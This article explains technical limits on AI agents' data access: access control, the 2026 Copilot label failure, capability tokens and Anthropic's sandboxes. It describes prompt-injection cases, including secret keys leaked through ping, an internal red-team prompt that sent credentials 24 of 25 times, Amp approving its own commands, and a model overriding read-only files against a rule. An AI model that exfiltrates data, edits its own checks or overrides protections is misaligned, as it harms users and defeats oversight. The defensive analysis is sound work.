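# Technical limits on what data AI systems can access, use and store

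## What a technical limit on data is and how it differs from a rule

A technical limit restricts what an AI system can do with data, and software or hardware enforces it whatever output the AI model produces. A legal rule is a duty that comes from a statute, regulation, court order or contract. People enforce it, usually after someone has broken it.

A company might use a language model to answer staff questions from a shared drive that also holds the payroll file. An administrator could instruct the assistant not to read that file, or could deny its user account permission to open it. On an ordinary day the two set-ups look the same, but they differ when a question seems to need salary figures, or when a stranger's document contains instructions to fetch them. With only the instruction in place, the file opens as soon as the model requests it. Without the permission, the operating system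 returns an error every time, regardless of what the model has read or why it made the request.

Instructions of this kind help, but less than one might hope. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI systems on 1,182 everyday tasks, with no attacker involved, and recorded whether each system pulled in personal data that the task did not need. Some tasks included an unnecessary file with a confidentiality warning in its name, visible to the system. The systems pulled in unneeded data in 7% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. A privacy instruction in the prompt cut the rate from 20.56% to 11.77% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 48.22% to 36.47% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but in this test the systems that completed more tasks also tended to read more data they did not need.

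An instruction also works only if the model can recognise the file it covers. In a test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a user asked the model to send a colleague everything in an onboarding folder. The personnel department had temporarily put a spreadsheet with pay guidance in the folder, named team-reference.xlsx. The model shared it along with the other two files. A separate program with a record of who may see each document blocked the transfer.

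### How an agent reaches data

A language model is a program that turns input text into output text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine the output. A model cannot open anything by itself. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let its outputs read data and cause actions. The model emits a tool call, a short structured request such as "read this file", and the harness, the ordinary program around the model, carries it out. The harness also passes data to the model and stores its memory. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop of repeated calls.

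Because the harness opens the file, a programmer can build a check into the harness. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the steps in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a user asks for a change to some code, ordinary software checks whether the file's path is inside the permitted project, loads a file of project notes, decides whether each write needs the user's confirmation, and then logs the change.

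Prompt injection is text in the data a model reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, an e-mail that an agent is asked to summarise may contain a sentence addressed to the agent. The attack is possible because the administrator's instructions, stored memories and retrieved documents all reach the model as a single sequence of text. Leong (2026) concedes in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* that markers in that sequence show where each part came from. However, a claim of authority inside a document is still only text written by the attacker.

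### Four restrictions, ranked by what breaks them

| Restriction | What it takes to get past it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | A run in which the model's output disregards it, or injected text that outweighs it | Probabilistic |
| Behaviour learned in training | An input unlike those in training, or enough attempts | Probabilistic |
| Check in software outside the model | A bug, a route the check does not cover, an over-wide permission, or a way to alter the check | Deterministic |
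| Restriction in hardware | A flaw in the chip, physical tampering, or control of the privileged software that configures it | Deterministic |

A probabilistic restriction works some of the time, and how often depends on the input. A deterministic restriction always produces the same result for the same request under the same settings, though that result can still be wrong.

An instruction works only because the model has been trained to follow instructions, so it can hardly be more reliable than that training. Leong ran 7,500 trials on 15 models with a system prompt that allowed reading and explicitly prohibited deletion, while varied attack prompts pushed the models to delete. The models issued the forbidden call in 1.76% of trials. This rate does not carry over to other systems, because Leong chose the models by availability and other rates in the same work varied widely with the wording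 and set-up.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or to ignore instructions that arrive inside documents. This behaviour is part of the model's weights, so no administrator has to write it down. The newest models resist standard attacks well. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), single attempts on AgentDojo, a common set of injection tests, succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5. The rates rose to 13.7% and 3.4% when the attacker aimed at a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, and to 32.4% and 7.5% when that attacker had three tries. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers a wide range of older and newer models, reports that 19.6% of runs were compromised on average.

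If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, retrying raises the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 13.7% and three attempts, this is 36%, close to the observed 32.4%. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical check that correctly denies access 99% of the time. Such a check has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

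Checks outside the model behave differently. Leong built one that requires every deletion to have a signed token naming the directory it covers. In 1,350 trials, the check rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before any model saw them. In the remaining trials, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's directory, and all failed. Thirty-four of those attempts used symbolic links, files that point to another location, which a plain comparison of path names would have let through. Leong calls this a test that the code works as written. It does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts, and a separate set of 473 attacks found one programming flaw, since repaired.

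The more troubling result was that in 31 of the 42 trials where an intermediary held a valid token, the intermediary caused deletions inside the directory the token covered. The check could not detect whether anyone wanted those files deleted.

Exact rules can also be the wrong rules, and a system that enforces them correctly can still leak data. Claude Code once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had left *ping*, a command that tests whether another computer responds, on the list of harmless ones. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how injected text got the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address that *ping* looked up, which sent them to the attacker's server.

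Adding a second language model as a guard does not move a system up the table. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, does not classify enforcement as deterministic when a language model writes the enforcement code, because injected text can reach that model too.

The hardware beneath this software can also enforce limits. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the basic design. A register in the processor holds a starting address and a length, and a circuit checks every memory reference against them, so a running program cannot reach memory outside its own range. Only a supervisor program, which runs with a privileged bit switched on, can load new values. This protection is strong but coarse. The circuit distinguishes only addresses, so software still has to work out which addresses hold the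 payroll file. Hardware can also supply attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software a computer is running, so that an outsider can check that the promised restrictions are in place.

### Access, use and storage

Access limits determine whether the payroll file can reach the model. Access control is a set of checks on which user or program may read or change each resource. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and programs the code inside can reach.

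Use covers everything that happens to data after the model reads it, and permission to read the data does little to determine which uses are allowed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. If the assistant sends those records to an outside service for processing, it discloses them to another party, even though it was allowed to read them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* gives a harder case, in which a user has an agent read a document that partners may see, then a confidential quarterly report, and then asks for a combined summary to send to an external partner. Each read looks safe by itself, and the breach appears only when they are combined.

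Two kinds of limit control how data is used. Egress control restricts what data may leave an environment and where it may go. Information-flow control labels data and enforces rules on where the data and anything derived from it may go. The labels usually form an ordered structure called a lattice, and relaxing a confidentiality label with authorisation is called declassification. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few computer systems could do this and that the mechanisms of those systems were incomplete.

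One form of storage is retention, which means keeping data in a log, an agent's memory file or a saved conversation after the request it was supplied for has been answered. Servers that save nothing limit retention directly. Training is another form of storage, because a model's weights can preserve parts of its training text. Limits on this form have to act before or during training.

### What a trustworthy check needs

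The standard for a check outside the model is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel of specialists under E. L. Glaser, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, studied how to do it safely. Panel member James Anderson wrote the report. The panel was concerned with a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program on the machine. An agent that has taken in an injected instruction is in much the same position.

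Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson then checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the hardware check did not run on every access. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse completely. A language model does worse on the same test because it has billions of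 weights, no one can prove how it will respond to every input, and the text it reads can change its behaviour. A few hundred lines of code in the harness could pass if the agent cannot edit them. Injected text led Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, to add commands to the approved list in its own settings file. This was a small instance of self-modification, in which a system changes its own harness, prompts, memory or weights.

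The study assumes that the hardware works properly and that the system has correctly identified each user, and it leaves physical security and communications to other measures.

Saltzer and Schroeder's companion principle of least privilege is to give every program and user only the permissions that the task needs. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. An assistant that answers questions about holiday entitlement, for example, does not need access to the payroll file. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing access by default and granting it only by explicit permission. A mistake in such a system usually locks out someone who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden files usually lets someone in unnoticed. A list that forbade "payroll" would have missed the spreadsheet named team-reference.xlsx.

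Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can state the permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to comment on a numbered issue in a project tracker and then summarise it. Only the comment requires write permission, and nobody knows which permissions are right until the user has typed the request.

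A protection that an agent's own account can remove is, in effect, an instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could get at file X. O'Hara's current permissions don't settle this, because O'Hara may be able to change them, or change who may change them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), one of three models overrode the protection on read-only files in 13 of 100 cases, even though a written rule prohibited it.

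### The legal principles

Legal rules bind organisations and people. For personal data in Europe, the main source is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Purpose limitation means an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in a way incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, describes this period as a strict minimum. The right to erasure, in Article 17, allows a person, on certain listed grounds, to have an organisation delete data about them without undue delay.

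Article 25 adds a duty to build such principles into the design of systems. Parts of the regulation may change, since the Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on a set of amendments in October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

None of these principles blocks an attempt to read a file. If the office assistant opens the payroll file to answer a question about holidays, the company may have breached data minimisation, but the salaries are still in the model's input, and nothing happens until someone notices and complains. File permissions can block the attempt, but they cannot specify what the data may be used for. An assistant that is allowed to read the payroll file to pay wages could use the same figures to draw up a list of people to dismiss, and it would pass every permission check.

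## Access permissions: Microsoft 365 Copilot and confidential email

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, has two separate controls on data. The user's permissions determine what Copilot can fetch, and a second set of rules can stop it from processing certain items even if the user is allowed to read them. In early 2026, the second control failed for two mail folders while the first kept working.

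### How Copilot gets its data

When a user types a question, Copilot searches the organisation's files and messages through Microsoft Graph, the interface to everything a customer stores in Microsoft 365. It also searches a semantic index, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. In Microsoft's example, a search for an e-mail praising a vendor's design work also looks for words like "elated" and "amazed". Copilot adds what it finds to the prompt, sends the prompt to the language model, and consults Graph again before returning the answer.

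The index covers the whole organisation, but a search returns only items the user could already open, and the language model does not determine which items those are.

Copilot also inherits every mistake in those permissions. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes an analyst who can read a library of board papers because someone added a project group to it three years ago. The analyst may never have noticed, but asking Copilot about the latest quarter now produces a summary of the papers. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for agents, says that office systems relied on friction to deter curious staff and that agents don't get tired. Bargury says Zenity has seen many such disclosures but gives no figures. The explanation is plausible without them, because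 Copilot can find a badly shared file in seconds, while an employee could once have searched for hours without finding it.

The second control is meant for cases like the analyst's. A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" on a file or message. A data loss prevention (DLP) policy is a set of rules that block certain actions on sensitive data, and one kind of rule stops Copilot from processing items with chosen labels. The analyst could still open the board papers, but Copilot could not summarise them, though it may still list them as sources. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows that Copilot also displays a message that organisational policy kept some content out of the answer.

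A rule that matches labels does not apply to unlabelled files. Microsoft plans a control for sensitive files and e-mails without labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected release date. The control will cover Cowork, Copilot's agent for longer tasks.

### The failure of early 2026

Microsoft (2025) planned to extend the label rule to email between June and September 2025. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential messages anyway. In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix and had scheduled its next update for 24 February.

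This chronology comes from *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026), which also describes its author's test of the rule. The author sent a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious Project Bunny, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot found the message and withheld its content. The fix had already reached that account, so the test shows only that the rule worked after the fix.

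Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the failure affected, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026), which also reports that the repair was still incomplete in mid-February and that Britain's National Health Service had flagged the problem internally. It is unclear whether the flaw had existed since the rule's release or arrived with a later change, so it lasted at least the twenty days between the first reports and the start of the fix. Sent Items is an obvious folder to test, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out, because it normally holds a copy of every confidential message a user sends.

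### Does Microsoft's reply answer the complaint?

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The spokesperson said that access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot had not behaved as intended, since it is designed to exclude protected content.

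The claim about access is probably true. Copilot searches with the user's own permissions, and these two folders hold messages the user wrote. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) notes that the folders presumably contain whole threads, including other people's messages, but the user would normally have already received those. None of the press accounts identifies anyone who learned something they could not have read in Outlook.

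However, the complaint was about processing. Copilot's search returns only items that the user can open, so the label rule removes only results that the user is already allowed to see. Microsoft could therefore have given the same reply if the rule had failed in every folder since its release. Customers set up the rule because they wanted a tighter restriction than read permission.

For encrypted items, Microsoft's permission system separates the right to open a text (VIEW) from the right to copy text out of it (EXTRACT), and Copilot needs both to summarise the item. An organisation can therefore let its staff read a document while preventing Copilot from summarising it. This would not have protected most of the messages in question, because whoever encrypts an item always keeps the EXTRACT right, and Copilot can always return people's own encrypted drafts to them. Double Key Encryption,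 a stronger option, blocks Copilot's access by having the customer hold one of two keys. Without it, these messages depended on the label rule to keep Copilot from using them.

A summary is also a new copy of the information. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft stores prompts and responses in encrypted form, with citations to the source material, and that administrators can search them. Microsoft says it does not train models on this data. The harm was therefore probably modest, but the statement that policies "remained intact" is true only of their settings. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, seems right to call the incident a failure of policy enforcement.

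### Every route needs the check

Microsoft has not published the faulty code, but the same user, label and rule gave different results in different folders. This suggests that the code handling those two folders skipped the check or misread its result.

Microsoft has explained a similar gap in more detail. Copilot can work on any document open in Word, including one on a USB stick. A background service called AugLoop retrieved the document's label from Graph using the file's address in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's two online file stores. A file on a USB stick has no such address, so the rule did not apply to it. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced a fix in which Word passes the label to AugLoop. After several delays, Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by the end of June.

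Other routes lacked the check by design. The table combines these notices with the gaps Microsoft listed in its documentation in spring 2026.

| Route to the content | Does the label rule apply? |
|---|---|
| File in SharePoint or OneDrive | Yes |
| E-mail sent since 1 January 2025 | Yes, except in Sent Items and Drafts during the failure |
| Older e-mail | No |
| Calendar invitation | No |
| File that the user uploads into a prompt | No |
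| Word, Excel or PowerPoint file stored elsewhere | Only since the 2026 repair |
| Channel Agent, an assistant for group conversations in Teams | No |

Uploads were still not covered in October, when Bertram published his tutorial. Even where the rules apply, a change to one can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Channel Agent checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so its answer can summarise a document that some readers have no right to open. The defence that nobody saw anything new would not hold in that case. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

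Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing property complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object. Putting the check at a point that all routes share is safer than adding it to each route separately, which requires programmers to remember it for every new folder, file location and assistant. Encryption comes close to such a shared check, since a program that cannot decrypt a file cannot summarise it by any route. Bertram writes that a label which encrypts without granting EXTRACT blocks summaries everywhere, but Microsoft lists an exception. Copilot in the Edge browser can use such a document if the user has it open in a tab, unless the organisation also runs DLP in Edge. With this kind of encryption, staff also lose the right to copy text from the file.

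### Lists, roles and tokens

Copilot brings all of its user's permissions to every task. Whether an agent can carry fewer depends on how the system records permissions.

An access control list belongs to a file or other object and names everyone who may use it. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "payroll clerk", that an administrator can give to many people at once. One narrow Microsoft role lets its holder edit the rules for Copilot but not read anyone's prompts or Copilot's answers. Unlike an access control list, a capability token is held by the user or program. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object it names.

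With a list, it is easy to see who can open the payroll file and to remove someone. But finding everything one employee can open means searching every object's list, which helps to explain why the analyst's access to the board papers went unnoticed for three years. With tokens, the set a program holds determines everything it can access, and the program can pass on one token without passing on the rest. Tokens are harder to take back, so designers usually make them expire quickly.

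How permissions are passed on matters because agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined the default settings of three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limit on what a delegated agent could do. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, did better because it ties each token to one server, but it cannot narrow permissions as work passes from agent to agent.

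Macaroons, a type of capability token, can do this. Suppose an agent may read a whole project folder and wants another agent to review one draft. The file service holds a secret key *K* and signs the original token, whose identifier is *id*, with a keyed hash (HMAC), a short code that nobody can compute without the key:

s₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

To add the condition c₁, "only draft.docx", the first agent uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

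s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

It passes on *id*, c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀. The reviewing agent can add a second condition, such as "only until 17:00", by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). It cannot remove the first condition, because that would require s₀, which nobody can compute from s₁. When a token arrives, the file service recomputes the chain from *K* and checks every condition. Holders can therefore only narrow a token's scope, and they can do so without asking anyone.

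This arithmetic doesn't require the first agent to narrow the token before passing it on. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore put a broker between the agents. At each handover, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the sub-task and works only for the receiving agent. In a simulation of 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with an ordinary shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

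Both figures follow from the set-up, since the shared credential covered everything and 1.5 was the average size of a sub-task. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. They themselves make the fairer point that, with the broker, the damage depends on the size of the sub-task and no longer grows with the size of the company's systems. In a separate test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to, so the scheme depends on reliable identity checks.

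### Four permissions for one report

The report-writing assistant in Zhou and Zhang's survey of November 2026 must also get its report reviewed and send it to a named recipient. It needs one permission to read the records and another to disclose them to an outside service, though it could avoid the disclosure by analysing the records locally. The reviewing agent is a separate party with its own identity, so the assistant needs a third permission to share the draft with it. Sending the final report requires a fourth, which covers the content, the recipient and the reviewer's approval.

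Real systems often treat permission to read data as permission to disclose it. A Microsoft document describes how outside AI applications connect to a customer's files. It compares Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise, so Microsoft has a reason to favour its own product. The user signs in and consents, and the outside service receives tokens that let it query any files the user can access. Microsoft checks each request, but the content then goes to the other company's servers.

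A restriction can also disappear between two components that both work correctly. Suppose the user allows the assistant to send summary *S* to Alice, and the system records this accurately. It then issues the assistant a credential that permits sending mail. The mail server verifies the credential, finds it genuine, and would deliver the summary to Bob just as readily. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this breaks as

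α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ gives everything those checks would let through, α translates that into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. Mail to Bob is only in the left side. The condition concerns what the system would allow, so a system can violate it for years before anyone misuses the extra access.

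Narrowing tokens does not fully solve this either. In another of the survey's examples, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Neither token grants more than the original, but together the agents can buy two items. The system has to keep a shared count, and check and reserve the item in a single step so that the agents cannot both claim it.

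### Least privilege when the agent makes the plan

Even after a user types a request, the permissions needed to carry it out depend on a plan the agent has not yet made, and the agent may have to look through some of the data before it can make that plan.

Even a perfect calculation of the permissions for a given plan can grant too much. Suppose one plan for the report analyses the approved records locally, while another retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable to that plan and still be unnecessary for the report. Zhou and Zhang would therefore have the agent look for a plan π that satisfies

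π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions the user has already granted. The system should ask for more access or propose a more modest result only if every plan in Π_q(g) needs permissions outside G. The formula does not rank the plans that qualify. One plan may read more sensitive files locally while another discloses less sensitive files to an outsider, and which is better depends on the organisation.

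One recent system, MiniScope, selects permissions to cover a plan the agent has proposed, while an intermediary keeps the reusable credentials from the agent. If that plan used an outside service, MiniScope would select permissions for it without looking for a plan that runs locally. Another system, Prudentia, shows the planner the policies and data labels beforehand, so that the agent can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. Prudentia depends on accurate labels, and Copilot's rule has the same weakness.

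Conseca writes a policy for each task using only context that the developer has marked as trusted, so a sentence in a retrieved document cannot add a recipient. Progent checks the arguments of each tool call against a policy and requires approval before that policy can expand. To avoid wearing users down with approval requests, Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. They also suggest granting limited permission to explore first, then requiring a separate request for any further access the final plan needs.

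CAPMAS matches the meaning of a sub-task to a set of permissions and issues a macaroon (a type of access token) for them. The cryptography reliably stops the next agent from widening those permissions. But if a language model chooses the permissions and gets them wrong, the file service will still enforce them.

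## Sandboxes: how Anthropic confines Claude in three products

A sandbox sets an outer limit that holds even when someone has chosen an agent's permissions badly.

Anthropic's May 2026 *How we contain Claude across products* describes the sandboxes around three products. Claude.ai is a chat service that can also run code. Claude Code, the programming agent, works on a developer's own computer. Claude Cowork does general office work, such as sorting files and drafting reports, for people who mostly do not program. The developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the account because companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. The account describes several failures, though only those that Anthropic found or outsiders reported.

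### Why Anthropic stopped relying on approval

When Claude Code launched, Claude could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, use the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, where people who see many requests pay less attention to each one.

The 93% does not prove this, since most requests from a programming agent are probably harmless and should be approved. Anthropic does not say how many of the approved requests a careful user would have refused, which is the figure that matters. Its usage data show that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt Claude more often mid-task. They had apparently switched from checking each step to watching for problems. Watching for problems gets harder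 as commands get longer and several agents work at once.

Anthropic therefore limited what Claude's commands can reach and removed most of the permission prompts within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut these prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic has not published a matching figure for harm prevented. The argument for safety is that a command confined to one folder and a few websites can do only limited damage, even if nobody reads it first.

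Anthropic also built an "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks each action. This model wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go further than the user wanted. Because it misses so many, Anthropic treats auto mode as an extra safeguard inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

### Three kinds of boundary

Every program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle those requests.

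An operating-system sandbox runs a program on the computer's normal kernel and has the kernel block some of its requests. A container gives the program its own set of files and list of running programs, but usually shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on top of a program called a hypervisor that shares out the real hardware. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor.

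The table shows what each product allowed in autumn 2026. Cowork has two columns because Anthropic has moved most of it from users' computers to its own servers.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork on the user's computer | Cowork in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Uploads, project files and data from connected services | Almost the whole computer, unless the user blocks parts of it | Folders the user connects | Files in the session, and connected folders through the desktop app |
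| Can write | A temporary container | The project folder, a temporary folder and any the user adds | Connected folders | A temporary sandbox, and connected folders through the desktop app |
| Can contact | Nothing, code libraries, listed domains or almost anything, depending on the setting | Domains that the user, an administrator or auto mode approves | Destinations the organisation allows | Destinations the organisation allows |
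| What survives | The chat, and files the user saves elsewhere | Every change to the project folder | Changed files, and a history on the computer | The session and its files, in the user's account |
| What enforces the limit | Container software and Anthropic's servers | The operating system, with a proxy for network traffic | The hypervisor for code, and the desktop app for Claude's own file tools | Anthropic's servers, with a proxy outside the sandbox |

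Data that persists after a session can carry an attack into the next one. An injected instruction in a temporary container disappears with the container, but if it is saved in a project's notes or an agent's memory, the harness loads it again at the start of every session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more of their working data.

### A temporary container for claude.ai

When Claude writes code in a chat, for example to turn a spreadsheet into charts, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, which handles most of the program's kernel requests so that few reach the real kernel. Each session starts with its own temporary files, and no two users share a container. Because the code doesn't run on the user's computer, Anthropic's main task was a traditional one: protecting its servers, and protecting customers from one another.

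The data at risk are whatever the user has brought into the chat. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that hidden instructions in a file or website could lead Claude to read data from a connected service and send them out through the container's network connection. An organisation can turn that connection off, limit it to package managers (services that supply ready-made code), allow package managers plus domains of its choice, or allow everything except a legal blocklist. New Enterprise customers start with the connection off. For Team customers, the same article gives two different defaults, so an administrator would do well to check the actual setting.

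Anthropic writes that turning the network off "eliminates this risk entirely". That is fair for code in the container but not for the product as a whole, because connectors, which link Claude to outside services, can still communicate whatever the network setting. If a company turns off the network but leaves a mail connector running, data can still leave through the connector.

### An operating-system sandbox for Claude Code

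Developers want Claude Code to work on their own files with their own tools, so confining it to a sealed container on a remote server would make it much less useful. Its sandbox instead works through the operating system, using Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap, which is easy to add to Linux. The restrictions apply to each shell command Claude runs and to every program the command starts.

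A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that relays connections. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each destination against a list of approved domains, which starts empty. Ping, a command once used to send secret keys out of Claude Code, cannot reach the network at all.

The sandbox has to limit both files and network access, because each limit can be bypassed without the other. A hijacked command with open network access could send away anything it was still able to read, and one with open file access could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox and use that program's connection. The sandbox therefore blocks changes to certain files even inside the project folder, including Claude Code's own settings. Otherwise, a command could approve its own future actions, much as Amp did when it edited its list of permitted commands.

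Reading is far less restricted. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a sandboxed command can by default read files that hold passwords and keys. There is no built-in list of such files to block, so the user has to name them. The sandbox is also off until someone turns it on. If it cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it, unless an administrator or user has changed that setting.

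The sandbox also doesn't cover Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages, which run under permission rules that the harness checks. Blocking a file for shell commands therefore doesn't block it for the built-in reading tool. Copilot's label rule had the same weakness, because it was checked on one route but not on another. By design, Claude can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the user or a second model, or runs without a prompt.

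Organisations can close most of these gaps by requiring the sandbox, forbidding retries and locking the list of domains. Developers can also run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. But these measures take deliberate effort, and Anthropic warns that the standard sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary".

A check can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code in a downloaded project run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. This happened because Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up. Anthropic has since changed it to read those settings only after the user agrees.

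### Twenty-four leaks in twenty-five runs

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's own staff persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

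Claude models are much better at resisting instructions that arrive in documents than instructions the user types. On a benchmark of document attacks, roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5% to 6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to its responses. The two tests are not directly comparable, but a large gap makes sense because Anthropic's defences in the model look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants. In the earlier test, the user had typed the instruction, so there was no conflict to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

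This is why only limits outside the model would have helped. The credentials would have stayed on the computer if the model had been unable to read the credential file, or if the network had blocked the unknown address. Neither limit depends on judging whether the request is honest.

The standard Claude Code sandbox would have provided only part of this protection. It lets commands read credential files, and in its ordinary mode it requires the user's approval to connect to a new domain. An employee who has just agreed to run a stranger's prompt might well approve the connection too. Reliable protection needs either a rule that stops commands from reading the credential file or a fixed list of domains that the employee cannot extend.

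After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A virtual machine for Cowork

Many of Cowork's users have never used a shell command, so Anthropic could not rely on them to judge one and wanted a boundary that required no decisions from them. The first version ran Claude inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Of the user's own files, Claude could see only the folder they had selected and a folder of Claude's settings. Passwords and keys stayed in the computer's own credential store.

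Users and administrators could make a folder read-only, allow changes to it, or allow changes but not deletions. A hijacked Claude could still ruin a folder it had permission to change, but could not access the rest of the disk.

The original Cowork had another advantage over Claude Code. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and a persuasive prompt or a tired user can lead to an exception. The original Cowork had no such program, so nothing could grant exceptions.

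The design proved too fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, Claude could not respond, even to help with the fault. So Anthropic moved the harness out of the virtual machine and onto the computer itself, but kept running the code that Claude writes inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security because that code is still confined.

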